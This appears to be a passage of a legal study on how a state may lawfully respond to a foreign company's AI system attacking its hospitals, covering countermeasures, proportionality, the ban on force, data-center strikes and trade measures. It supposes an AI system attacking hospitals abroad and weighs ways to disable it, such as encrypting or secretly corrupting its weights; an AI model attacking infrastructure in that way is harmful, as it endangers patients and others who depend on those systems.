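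Slovakia took over the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up. It mainly argued that the diversion was lawful because it came as close as possible to carrying out the treaty. Slovakia also said that Czechoslovakia had a duty to limit the losses Hungary had caused, and it offered the law of countermeasures only as a fallback. The International Court of Justice rejected the main argument. It also held that a principle of limiting losses might affect how much compensation a state can claim, but could not justify an otherwise wrongful act. The finding on limiting losses matters to V because a government that wiped a foreign server would first argue that it was containing the damage.

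The Court then listed the conditions for a countermeasure. Czechoslovakia met the first two, a prior wrongful act by Hungary and a demand to end it, but its response was disproportionate. It had taken sole control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of an equitable and reasonable share of the water, with continuing effects on the ecology of the Szigetköz, the Hungarian land along the river. Hungary had agreed in 1977 to divert the water, but only for a joint project with shared benefits. Hungary did not forfeit its basic right to the river by breaking the treaty.

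The Court did not decide whether the diversion was reversible because it had already found it disproportionate. It did call reversibility a condition, reasoning that a measure meant to induce compliance "must therefore be reversible". The judgment supports the requirement but does not show how strict it is. Slovakia had described the diversion as temporary and reversible. Judge Vladlen Vereshchetin, dissenting, considered the diversion a lawful countermeasure as long as Hungary persisted in its breach (International Court of Justice, 1997).

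The outcome of *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997) suggests why the question matters. According to the International Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, the Court told both countries to carry out their treaty while taking account of how the facts had changed since 1989. One of those changes was the dam at Čunovo. Its builders had called the project provisional, but any settlement now had to take it into account.

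### What governments say about reversibility

Few national positions mention the reversibility requirement. The Czech Republic says that countermeasures must be reversible as far as possible. Denmark agrees, but concedes that the precise meaning of reversibility in cyberspace "is not clear". The Netherlands and Ireland ask only that countermeasures be temporary, which is a different test because an operation that lasts ten minutes can permanently erase a disk.

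In the passages that CCDCOE reproduces in *Countermeasures*, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Norway list other limits but not reversibility. This omission probably does not mean that they reject it. The European and Chinese members of Chen and colleagues' group both accept the rule in the Commission's wording. The question Denmark raises remains open, and for an AI system the answer depends on what V does to the machines.

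### Seven ways to stop the system

The table starts with the measures that are easiest to undo. It covers a case in which V has a right to take countermeasures and the company in H runs a single model.

| Measure | What can come back | Who restores it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the system's network traffic | The full service, within minutes | V, by lifting the block | Business lost during the block |
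| Cutting the building's power | The service, minus any work the system had not saved | V or the power company, then the operator | Restarting the machines, some failed parts, and losses for everyone else in the building |
| Encrypting the weights and keeping the key | The same model | V hands over the key and the company decrypts the files | Lost business, and the risk that V loses the key |
| Deleting one copy of the weights | The same model, if another copy exists | The company | Time to find, check and reload the other copy |
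| Deleting all copies | At best a similar model | The company, by retraining | A full training run |
| Corrupting the weights unnoticed | The same model, if a clean copy survives | The company, once V or someone else tells it | Checking every backup, and harm from wrong answers in the meantime |
| Burning out the chips | The model, if its weights are stored elsewhere, but not the chips | The company, by buying new ones | New hardware and the wait for delivery |

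Encryption is the most useful of these to V, because V can reverse it by handing over a key but the company cannot reverse it alone. Technically, the ransomware groups did the same thing to Costa Rica, so the difference has to lie in V's right to act and in what V demands. V also has to stop the program already running, since encrypting a file on disk does not affect a copy loaded into the chips' memory. It should test the key on a sample and store it in more than one place. If V loses the key and no other copy exists, it has in effect deleted the model.

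Secret corruption ranks below deletion even though a clean copy may survive. The company will not repair a model it believes is working, its routine backups may gradually replace the good copies with corrupted ones, and customers cannot undo decisions they based on wrong answers. V could reduce the damage by recording every weight it changed and giving H the record later. But while the corruption stays secret, H does not know it could regain anything by complying.

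The bottom of the ranking is open to argument. Suppose the company trained its model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, which it rented for $2 an hour each. If its data and code survive, repeating the run would cost about $86 million. Buying 20,000 new chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each would cost $600 million. On these invented figures, burning out the chips would cause far more financial damage than destroying the model. But new chips do the same job as the old ones, whereas a retrained model would have different weights and might behave differently. Customers who had adapted the old model to their own needs would have to repeat that work.

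Under Article 49(3), both measures are hard to defend if blocking or encryption would have worked. Burning out chips might also be a use of force by V, which no countermeasure may involve.

### Deleting weights that have a backup

V might argue that deletion is reversible because any sensible company keeps backups. If the company has a backup, deletion is easy to defend but nearly useless, because the company can reload the model, perhaps within hours, and the attack may resume. If there is no backup, deletion stops the system but nobody can reverse it.

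Even a short interruption could give hospitals time to disconnect their networks, or H's police time to reach the data center. But V could have gained those hours by blocking traffic, without relying on a backup it had not seen. If the backup turns out to be missing or damaged, V has permanently destroyed the model, and blaming the company's carelessness would be a weak defense because V had a safer measure available.

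V could copy the weights before deleting them and return them once H complies, which would make the deletion reversible while still leaving the company without the model. But V would then hold a dangerous AI system and the company's most valuable trade secret, and H could reasonably doubt that V would give up its own copy. Encrypting the weights where they are stored would also reversibly deny the company the model, without moving it.

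The case for deletion is strongest when no reversible measure works, for example because the company keeps evading the block or V is about to lose access to the building's network. "As far as possible" then allows deletion, provided it is proportionate and aimed at making H comply. V would also need some reason to believe it could reach every copy that mattered. If the operator has already sent the weights to three other countries, erasing them in H would destroy property without ending the danger.

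### How much harm is proportionate

Article 51 requires countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question. The *Naulilaa* tribunal used a looser test in 1928, condemning only reprisals out of all proportion to the act that provoked them. Dias reads Article 51 as giving the injured state less latitude than that test did. Article 51 does not require V to inflict an equal loss.

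The 1978 *Air Services* case between France and the United States shows how loosely a tribunal may measure proportionality. The American countermeasure, suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles, looks more drastic than the French breach, which was stopping Pan Am from changing aircraft in London. The tribunal said that a countermeasure must have some degree of equivalence with the breach, but that judges can assess this only by approximation. It did not simply compare Pan Am's losses with those of the French airlines. It also weighed the principle at stake, since the United States had built its air transport policy on similar agreements with many other countries. On that basis, it found that the American measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate", though one of the arbitrators, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts.

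That reasoning would help V. Restoring a hospital's files may cost little compared with the value of a data center, but V could say that the dispute is about whether states must stop AI systems on their soil from attacking hospitals abroad. The argument is weak because almost any government can claim that its own grievance involves a great principle. The Danube judgment helps correct for this, because the Court focused on what the countermeasure took from Hungary. V therefore has to consider H's rights as well as its own injury. The Chinese members of Chen and colleagues' group complain that even the Court's criteria remain unclear in practice.

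Those lawyers also point out that the same damage can harm one state more than another. Losing internet access would hurt a highly digital country far more than one that depends on it less. This is a good reason not to assume that an attack on computers justifies the same attack in return. For example, V's hospitals might be able to work on paper for a day, while H's banks might not be able to work at all.

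A harder disagreement is over whether V may do more harm than it has suffered when nothing less would end the breach. Suppose the AI system is copying appointment records from one clinic, and V can stop it only by shutting down the whole building. Dias writes that Ireland, Japan and the United States have argued that proportion should take account of what it takes to make the responsible state comply. Denmark's position and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* seem to lean the same way, and Austria once suggested that necessity was the true test. On this view V might be entitled to shut down the building.

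According to the Commission, proportion limits even a measure that is necessary to secure compliance. This is the better reading because Article 51 requires the response to be commensurate with the injury and does not mention effectiveness. Dias also warns that treating any necessary measure as proportionate could legitimize excessive countermeasures, since it would permit more harm the more stubborn the wrongdoer was. Under the Commission's reading, V may have to tolerate a small wrong or respond with a less effective measure.

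### The banks in H's building

Suppose now that the attack has closed emergency departments across V, and that H's regulator has known about it for two days and done nothing. Encrypting the weights and stopping the machines that run the model would very probably be proportionate, because the harm to V is grave and most of the loss in H would fall on the company whose system is causing it.

Cutting power to the whole building is much harder to justify because it would also stop the banks' computers, and people in H might then be unable to pay for food or medicine. The Commission quotes a 1997 comment on economic sanctions in which a UN human rights committee distinguished pressure on a country's governing elite from suffering inflicted on its most vulnerable groups. V could go further if H's army were running the system, since H's wrong would then be the attack itself.

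Duration matters too. V might be able to justify cutting power for an hour if patients were in immediate danger and it could not single out the right machines, but it could hardly justify a week. If V can isolate the AI system but cuts off the banks anyway to increase the pressure on H's government, a tribunal would have good reason to call the measure excessive.

V has to work much of this out before it acts. Germany warns that cyber countermeasures are especially prone to unwanted side effects because many institutions share the same infrastructure. Margulies argues that proportion should include a duty to take feasible precautions, such as mapping the target network in advance, having a second system monitor any autonomous software, and helping to repair damage afterward. He presents this duty as still emerging, but suggests that courts and other governments should judge a state's choices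 more leniently if it takes such precautions.

### What the customers in T can claim

Countermeasures may be aimed only at the responsible state, so V has no excuse for breaking an obligation it owes to T. But T usually has no claim if its businesses merely lose service when V interrupts machines in H.

Losses in T may still count in judging whether the measure was proportionate. The European members of Chen and colleagues' group lean toward counting them, and the Chinese members would have V prioritize measures with little effect on other states. A power cut that stops businesses in T could therefore be disproportionate toward H, even though T has no claim of its own.

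V might breach T's rights if it disrupted communications that it had promised T in a treaty not to disrupt, or if its malware spread from H and disabled government computers in T. V could reply that the effect was unforeseeable or too remote from what it did, and Dias accepts that there may then be no breach. That defense would be weak if V had designed the malware to spread by itself.

The same rule limits any attempt to delete every copy of the model. If a backup is stored in T, V's right to act against H does not entitle it to access a computer there. V would need T's consent, or a breach by T. Merely having the file on its territory would not be a breach, but T might commit one if V told it about the copy and T then knowingly let someone use the copy to attack the hospitals.

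If V has breached T's rights, T can demand that V restore the affected systems and pay for the losses. If V refuses, T, as an injured state, can take its own countermeasures in proportion to the harm it suffered. Margulies would also have V supply third states with a software patch where it can. V would be wise to have the patch ready before it acts.

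## The ban on force and the disabling of data centers

Burning out the chips in H's data center would be hard to reverse. More fundamentally, if the damage amounts to a use of force, the operation cannot be a countermeasure, however serious H's breach was. Article 50(1)(a) of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) preserves every state's duty under the UN Charter to refrain from "the threat or use of force".

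That duty comes from Article 2(4) of the Charter, which bars states from using or threatening force against another state's territory or independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. V may use force on H's territory only with H's consent, with the Security Council's authorization, or in self-defense against an armed attack.

V might reply that a small strike on one building threatens neither H's territory nor its independence. Britain made a similar argument about sweeping mines in Albanian waters, and the International Court of Justice rejected it in the *Corfu Channel* case. Most lawyers think the ban's references to territory and independence emphasize the ban rather than narrow it.

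### The case against forcible countermeasures

In 1970 the General Assembly adopted the Friendly Relations Declaration, a statement of the basic principles of international law, without a vote. States have a duty under the Declaration to refrain from reprisals that involve force. It is not a treaty, but governments negotiated its wording for years, and courts treat it as strong evidence of customary international law.

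In 2007 the arbitral tribunal in *Guyana/Suriname* applied the same rule to countermeasures. In June 2000 Surinamese patrol boats had approached an oil rig working under a Guyanese license in disputed waters and ordered the crew to leave within 12 hours or face the consequences. The crew left. Suriname defended the order as law enforcement and, failing that, as a countermeasure. The tribunal held that the order was an unlawful threat of force and that countermeasures may not involve force. It awarded Guyana no compensation because it thought drawing the maritime boundary was a sufficient remedy for the injury.

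Nobody fired a shot in that dispute, so the ruling also limits what V may threaten when it warns H. V can threaten to freeze H's assets, but threatening to bomb the data center itself breaches Article 2(4) unless V has a right to act in self-defense. The threats that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on are subject to the same rule when they include physical strikes.

### Judge Simma's exception

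A minority of lawyers would allow limited force in response to limited force. Their best-known authority is an opinion by Bruno Simma, a German judge, in the *Oil Platforms* case between Iran and the United States. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit an American-flagged tanker off Kuwait, and in April 1988 a mine damaged an American warship. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms after each incident. The International Court of Justice found in 2003 that the attacks did not qualify as self-defense, but it dismissed the claim Iran had brought under a trade treaty on other grounds.

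Simma (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma*, agreed that the American attacks were unjustified but thought the Court had said too little about force. In his view, a state that faces hostile military action below the level of an armed attack may respond with military measures if they are defensive, immediate and proportionate. He found that the American attacks did not meet these conditions. He based his view partly on a remark about countermeasures in the Court's 1986 Nicaragua judgment.

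This argument is based on a real gap in the law. The Charter bans all force between states but permits self-defense only against an armed attack, which the Court treats as a graver use of force. If H's border guards fire a few shots into V every week, V may be the victim of unlawful force without gaining the right to shoot back. The United States avoids the problem by holding that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defense, so it does not need forcible countermeasures.

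Simma's solution would create a different problem, because two governments that each believed the other had fired first could keep exchanging small strikes, and each could regard its own as lawful. He was a member of the International Law Commission when it adopted the Articles, and he acknowledged in his opinion that it had strictly excluded force from its concept of countermeasures. His proposal looks more like small-scale self-defense, since the aim is to repel force under way, not to press a state into compliance. The majority view is the better statement of the law on countermeasures, even if soldiers under fire may defend themselves on the spot. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom exclude forcible countermeasures in their national positions on cyber operations, though a minority of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*'s experts sided with Simma.

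Even if Simma is right, V would gain little. V could respond only if H had used force first, and a government that merely failed to supervise an AI company has not used force. The response must also be immediate, so a strike that came days later, after a demand and an offer to talk, would be too late.

### Where force begins

V may not use force, so it needs to know which ways of disabling a data center count as force. A missile strike plainly does. Under the most widely used test for cyber operations, stated in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be one. V can apply this test by asking whether the same result would count as force if saboteurs or an aircraft had produced it.

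The manual lists factors that governments are likely to weigh, including how severe the harm is, how quickly and directly it follows, how deeply the operation intrudes into protected systems, and whether the military carried it out. Severity matters most, and the experts agreed that an operation that injures people or physically damages property is a use of force unless the harm is trivial. They could not agree on when an operation that causes no injury or physical damage is a use of force.

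The Charter's history supports a narrow reading of the ban. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Brazil proposed extending it to economic measures, and the other governments rejected the proposal. A trade embargo is therefore not a use of force, even if it costs a country billions. Under Israel's 2020 position, an act is a use of force only if it is expected to cause physical damage, injury or death, though Israel leaves room to reconsider as practice develops. The United States also focuses on death, injury and significant destruction. Several other governments read the ban more broadly.

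| State and date | What might count as force |
|---|---|
| France (2019) | An operation without physical effects, depending on factors such as its origin, its target and its actual or intended effects |
| Netherlands (2019) | An operation with a very serious financial or economic impact |
| Australia (2020) | Serious damage to a state's critical infrastructure or functioning |
| Norway (2021) | Digital sabotage of the banking system, or other operations that cause widespread economic effects and destabilization |
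| Singapore (2021) | A sustained, long-term outage of critical infrastructure, which might even be an armed attack |

These governments mostly say only that such operations may be force. Loss of function is the more convincing of the two extensions, because a server that malware has made permanently useless needs replacing just as a burned one does. Lost revenue is harder to distinguish from the effects of an embargo, and the drafters of the Charter deliberately left embargoes out of the ban.

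A broad definition also restricts any government that adopts it. Singapore's view protects its own power grid and banks from long outages, but it would prevent Singapore from imposing a comparable outage on another state as a countermeasure.

### Five operations against a data center

The table shows how both approaches apply to operations that V might consider, assuming that H has not consented, V has no right of self-defense, and the Security Council has not acted.

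| Operation | If force requires physical damage, injury or death | If loss of function or economic harm can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| An outage of one day | Not force | Very unlikely to be force |
| An outage of one month | Not force | Possibly force, if essential services depend on the building |
| Overheating that ruins the chips | Force, unless the damage is trivial | Force, unless the damage is trivial |
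| Cutting off a power plant that also supplies a city | Force if the operation wrecks equipment or people foreseeably die | Possibly force even without damage, if the blackout lasts |
| A missile | Force | Force |

The first row has an exception. Australia counts indirect consequences that an attacker could reasonably expect, so a one-day outage might be a use of force if V knew that patients would die when a hospital lost its systems.

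Whether the month-long outage counts as force depends largely on who uses the data center. Singapore's example concerns critical infrastructure, and an AI company's chatbot hardly qualifies. If H's banks and tax office run on the same servers, France, the Netherlands, Norway and Singapore all have grounds for calling the outage force. V would be safer repeating short interruptions that it can justify each time, although a tribunal might consider their combined effect.

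Overheating the chips risks being a use of force. To ruin them, V would have to break into the cooling controls and defeat the safeguards that slow or shut off overheating chips. If the safeguards work, the result is an outage, but if they fail, V may have destroyed thousands of chips. It will have trouble calling that unexpected after tampering with the cooling. Such destruction is a use of force under the scale-and-effects test, because bombing the same hall would be one. H might then claim a right to respond militarily, on the American view that any unlawful force can justify self-defense.

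The power plant is the hardest target to classify. Opening its circuit breakers for an hour does little damage, and engineers can close them again. Wrecking a turbine is physical destruction and could leave the city without power for months. But even a blackout without broken machinery stops water pumps, traffic signals and medical equipment in people's homes. In 2012 Harold Koh, the US State Department's legal adviser, gave three examples of cyber force: causing a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a populated area, and disabling air traffic control so that planes crash. In each example the cyber attack harms people through its physical effects, so V should expect other governments to judge a blackout by its effects on the city.

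### Stuxnet

The closest precedent for ruining chips by remote control is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper from the Australian Army's research center, describes how it worked. The malware, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed, infected computers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges, damaging about 1,000 of them, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Because the plant's computers had no outside connection, the malware had to find its targets and act without anyone directing it.

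Stuxnet looks like a use of force on the scale-and-effects test, because breaking 1,000 centrifuges with hammers or explosives would have been one. The first edition of the *Tallinn Manual* (2013) also treats it as a use of force, and some of its experts considered it an armed attack. However, Corn and Jensen point out in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that no state has called Stuxnet a use of force, although many people have.

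The silence over Stuxnet is weak evidence that states consider such damage lawful. The United States and Israel never officially admitted the operation, so they offered no legal justification for other states to accept or reject. Iran had reasons to play down a humiliating failure at a secret site. No government has defended Stuxnet as a countermeasure, so the case provides no opinio juris for a customary rule permitting such sabotage.

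V therefore cannot rely on Stuxnet to justify destroying hardware. The case suggests that a state whose equipment is damaged may choose not to call the damage a use of force, perhaps to avoid pressure to retaliate. But V would run the risk that H would not do the same, and V might be unable to stop the program if H complied during the operation.

### The attacks on data centers in 2026

In 2026 governments began attacking data centers with drones and missiles. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on February 28. On March 1 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, causing fires and power failures, and firefighting did further damage. Soon afterward a drone damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, possibly by landing nearby. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt give this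 account in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites, although most customers had recovered from backups or copies elsewhere, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Data centers in Iran also came under fire. On March 11 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit one belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran, according to an article from Georgia Tech.

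Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Klonowska and Schmitt observe that it is unclear how bombing the sites would identify their role.

Russia also attacked data centers in Ukraine in the autumn. On September 25 its forces damaged a Datagroup center in Kyiv, but the center's services continued from backup sites. A strike the next day forced a Cosmonova center to close and interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). By October 8 Russia had damaged or destroyed centers belonging to at least eight companies. Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reported the ministry's claim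 that two of those companies, Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, provided internet service to Ukraine's armed forces.

Ukraine responded by attacking Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Drones stopped all work at its data center in Sasovo, disabled part of another in the Kaluga region and took a third, near Vladimir, offline. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that Kyiv described the attacks as retaliation for Russian strikes on similar targets. President Volodymyr Zelensky said, "We hit back" (quoted in Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026)). By October 23 Ukraine had also struck sites belonging to the bank Sber and the social network VKontakte. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reports that payments, navigation and cloud services were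 failing and that experts expected repairs to take months or years.

### Why these attacks are poor precedents for V

All of this happened in armed conflicts, where different legal tests apply. An attacker must first establish that a data center is a military objective, meaning it makes an effective contribution to military action and that destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If in doubt, the attacker must treat the building as civilian, so Iran could not lawfully bomb a data center to find out what it was for. Buzatu (2026) adds in *Bombing Clouds* that public information does not establish that the Amazon sites were handling any military work.

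Russia's explanation is at least legally relevant, since a data center that carries an army's communications can be a military objective. Ukraine cited retaliation, but Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers do not make Yandex's data centers military objectives. To justify the strikes, Ukraine would need to show that those centers supported the Russian war effort, and Zelensky declined to give details. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt 2026) examines both governments' justifications under the law of armed conflict.

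None of these explanations mentions countermeasures, and V could not rely on them in peacetime. A dangerous AI system run by a company in H may be an excellent military target in a war between H and V, but the two states are not at war. Even if V showed that the building was useful to an enemy, that would not prove that H had breached an obligation.

The rules on harm to bystanders differ too. The United States and Israel treat the whole of a building that the military uses as a target, so on their view an attacker need not count damage to civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees. A state taking a countermeasure, however, has to weigh the harm to the banks in H's building when it judges whether the measure is proportionate.

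Caution is also warranted because the law of armed conflict binds aggressor and defender alike. A strike can therefore hit a legitimate military target and still be part of an unlawful war. The International Law Commission kept the subjects separate for the same reason, and the commentary in *Countermeasures* leaves the use of force and wartime reprisals to their own rules.

The attacks are more useful to V as evidence of what happens when a data center fails. The Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026) reports that the Yandex outages disrupted airport websites, digital wallets and glucose monitors, and that public bodies in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova appear to rely on the company's email or other network services. V's planners could easily overlook uses such as glucose monitoring when listing what a data center in H supports.

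### When the building also runs hospital systems

A countermeasure that stays below the level of force can still violate Article 50, which also protects fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals, other peremptory norms, and the inviolability of diplomats and consulates. Suppose H's data center holds, besides the AI system and the banks, patient records and medication orders for H's largest hospital. V's own hospitals are under attack, and V is considering cutting the building's power.

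The right to life is the most serious obstacle, but it is disputed whether V must respect that right for patients in another country. In April 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Serbian state broadcaster's building in Belgrade and killed 16 people. Two years later the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear the relatives' case because it considered the dead outside the jurisdiction of the NATO states. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee took a broader view, saying that a state must respect the right to life of people abroad if its activities affect that right directly and in a reasonably foreseeable way.

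The Committee's view is more persuasive for a planned operation. V has time to find out who depends on the servers, and it would be strange if V could avoid a duty it has at home by sending malware across a border. Article 50 does not settle the dispute because it only preserves the human rights obligations V already has. But V would gain little by showing that those obligations do not apply abroad. If patients foreseeably die because V cut the power, other states may call the operation a use of force, and it would probably also be disproportionate.

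The Geneva Conventions and their first Additional Protocol prohibit reprisals against the wounded, medical staff and hospitals, among others, but only in armed conflict. In a war, V could not attack H's hospital because H had attacked one of V's. In peacetime, human rights and proportionality lead to the same conclusion, so V could not harm H's patients to put pressure on H for failing to control an AI company.

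Peremptory norms are rules from which no state may depart, such as the prohibitions of genocide, torture and slavery. They would seldom rule out a power cut. They could matter if V instead altered medical records, for instance so that members of one ethnic group received the wrong treatment, which no breach by H could excuse.

Countermeasures must also respect diplomatic inviolability. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, an embassy's archives are inviolable wherever they are, and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies this to electronic files. If H's embassy in V stores its files in the same data center as the AI system, V may not read, delete or encrypt them while looking for the system. It is less clear whether a brief power cut would violate the archives, because the files would remain intact and private. V also may not search the embassy or detain H's ambassador to put pressure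 on H.

Cutting off only the machines that run the AI system would avoid most of these problems, but may be difficult to do from outside. Cloud companies move work between machines and sites, and Buzatu notes that outsiders can rarely see what a facility is processing. If V cannot tell the machines apart, it could ask H or the data center's operator which systems the hospital uses, or offer the hospital time to switch to backups. If neither H nor the operator will answer, V is still not entitled to assume that the patients are safe.

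## Sanctions, export controls and other responses outside cyberspace

V can avoid most of these problems by not targeting the data center. Since a countermeasure need not match the breach in kind, V may respond to an attack on its hospitals by freezing assets or closing its airspace. Much of the pressure V can apply needs no legal excuse, because V never promised H what it is withholding.

### Telling retorsion from a countermeasure

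V should first check whether a measure would breach an obligation it owes to H. It has to check its treaties with H on trade, investment and aviation, including their exceptions, and customary rules such as the immunity of state property. A measure that fits a treaty exception does not breach that treaty. If the measure breaches no obligation, it is retorsion. Otherwise, it must meet all the conditions for countermeasures, starting with a prior wrongful act by H.

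The name a government gives a measure does not determine whether it is retorsion or a countermeasure. The International Law Commission's commentary in *Countermeasures* calls the word "sanction" imprecise. One sanctions package can contain both a visa ban, which is nearly always retorsion, and a freeze on central bank reserves, which may not be.

The International Court of Justice ruled on the legality of such measures in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. The United States had stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90 percent and, in May 1985, imposed a trade embargo. The Court did not regard any of these measures as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, but it held that the embargo breached a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries.

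Retorsion suits a state with little evidence, because V does not have to show that H knew about the attack. V also does not have to give notice or stop when the attack stops. In the national positions collected by CCDCOE (2024), Germany recommends retorsion where a countermeasure would be disproportionate or politically unfeasible. The Czech Republic says several states may engage in retorsion jointly if none of them has promised not to. Norway counts publicly blaming another state as retorsion in itself. Retorsion can also take place in cyberspace, for example by sending warnings to another state's hackers or watching them through decoy systems on one's own network.

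Lawyers disagree about whether retorsion must be proportionate, according to a study guide from Oxford University Press. Such a requirement would be odd, because a state does not normally have to justify lawful acts.

### Nine measures

The table assumes that V and H both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

| Measure | What could make it a breach | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing new chip exports | The WTO's ban on export restrictions | Retorsion if a security exception applies |
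| Revoking export licenses already granted | The same ban, or a treaty promising H the chips | Retorsion if exceptions cover both |
| Banning H's officials from entering V | A free-movement treaty, or a duty to admit UN delegates | Retorsion |
| Cutting off H's access to cloud servers in V | Promises on trade in services, or a treaty on shared infrastructure | Usually retorsion |
| Freezing a private company's assets | An investment treaty, or the owner's human rights | Retorsion if neither stands in the way |
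| Freezing H's central bank assets | State immunity | Probably a countermeasure |
| Closing V's airspace to H's aircraft | A treaty granting overflight or landing rights | Countermeasure if such a treaty is in force |
| Suspending a trade concession | V's WTO tariff commitments | Retorsion only if a security exception applies |
| Suspending a treaty after a material breach | Nothing, if V meets the treaty-law conditions | Neither, because treaty law has its own rule |

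Restricting cloud access is the most useful of these responses for V. The Netherlands says that a state may limit or cut off another state's access to servers on its own territory, unless the two have a treaty on mutual access. If the company in H rents some of its computing power from a data center in V, V can have the data center cut off that computing power without entering H's networks.

Freezing the company's money could breach an investment treaty. If the treaty gives the company rights of its own, as in the Corn Products case, H's breach does not excuse the freeze. V may do better to use its criminal law, which Dias lists among the alternatives to countermeasures. V's courts could order the seizure of the company's assets in V as part of an investigation into the attack.

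Central bank reserves belong to the state, and international law protects them from seizure by foreign courts. Some lawyers think this immunity does not apply to a freeze that a government orders without going to court. If they are right, the freeze may be retorsion, but V would be safer assuming that it needs an excuse. States that Russia had not attacked froze Russian reserves, but this does not settle the point because the legal basis of such sanctions is ambiguous, according to *Third-party countermeasures*.

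Governments sometimes make different legal arguments in different forums. In 2017 Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft and accused Qatar of financing terrorism. At the International Court of Justice they defended the closure as a countermeasure. But *Trade Countermeasures for Breaches of International Law Outside the WTO* (Azaria, 2022) finds no sign that Saudi Arabia used this defense at the WTO, where it relied on a security exception. In 2020 the Court decided only that the UN's civil aviation body could hear the dispute, not whether the closure was lawful.

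The last row of the table concerns Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. If H commits a material breach of a treaty with V, meaning that it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose, V may suspend or terminate that treaty. During a suspension, V's duties under the treaty do not apply, whereas a countermeasure leaves them in force. Article 60 is also much narrower, because it covers only the treaty that H breached. If H has promised V in a treaty to keep imported chips away from hackers, V might suspend that treaty after the attack, but it could not use Article 60 to suspend a fishing agreement.

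V must normally give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. In the Danube dispute, Hungary gave six days' notice in May 1992 that it was terminating the dam treaty. The International Court of Justice held that the announcement was premature because Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted the river.

### Security exceptions in trade law

WTO members have promised each other not to exceed agreed tariffs and, with some exceptions, not to restrict exports. Most trade measures against H would therefore breach these commitments unless an exception applies. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or in goods destined for a military, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international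 relations".

The United States reads the words "which it considers" as leaving the whole decision to the member. WTO panels have rejected that reading since 2019, when one ruled on Ukraine's complaint about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia by road and rail. The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency, which it defined as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic disputes do not count unless they raise defense, military or public-order interests. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine met the definition and the panel gave it wide discretion over which measures were necessary.

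Saudi Arabia had only partial success with the same exception in 2020. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency and that this justified measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it saw no connection between Saudi security and the country's failure to prosecute a company that was pirating the broadcaster's programs. In December 2022, panels rejected American security defenses of tariffs on steel and aluminum and of a labeling rule for goods from Hong Kong. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeals, so those rulings never became binding.

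An AI attack that closed emergency departments across V would probably be a crisis under this definition, but the theft of a few companies' data probably would not. V would also have to connect the measure to its security, which would be easy for a ban on selling chips to the AI company but very hard for a tariff on H's cheese.

It is doubtful whether V could instead defend the cheese tariff at the WTO as a countermeasure, because of a 2006 Appellate Body ruling on the Mexican soft drink tax that Corn Products and Archer Daniels Midland also challenged. Mexico argued that it was enforcing American obligations under the North American trade agreement, and relied on an exception for measures that secure compliance with "laws or regulations". The Appellate Body held that these words refer to a member's domestic law, not to another state's international obligations. It was also concerned that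 WTO panels would otherwise have to judge disputes unrelated to the WTO.

Azaria disputes the common view that this rules out trade countermeasures. States must take breaches of WTO law to the WTO's own dispute system, but she argues that the WTO agreements do not clearly remove the right to use trade measures against breaches of other rules, such as the ban on force. She answers concerns about the predictability of trade by noting that such measures must meet strict conditions, and that a WTO panel could check them when a state raises the defense. Her argument is persuasive as a reading of the text, since states should not lose a customary right because a treaty is silent. But V would take a risk by relying on it alone, because the Appellate Body's reasoning supports the opposite view.

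### Chip export controls in late 2026

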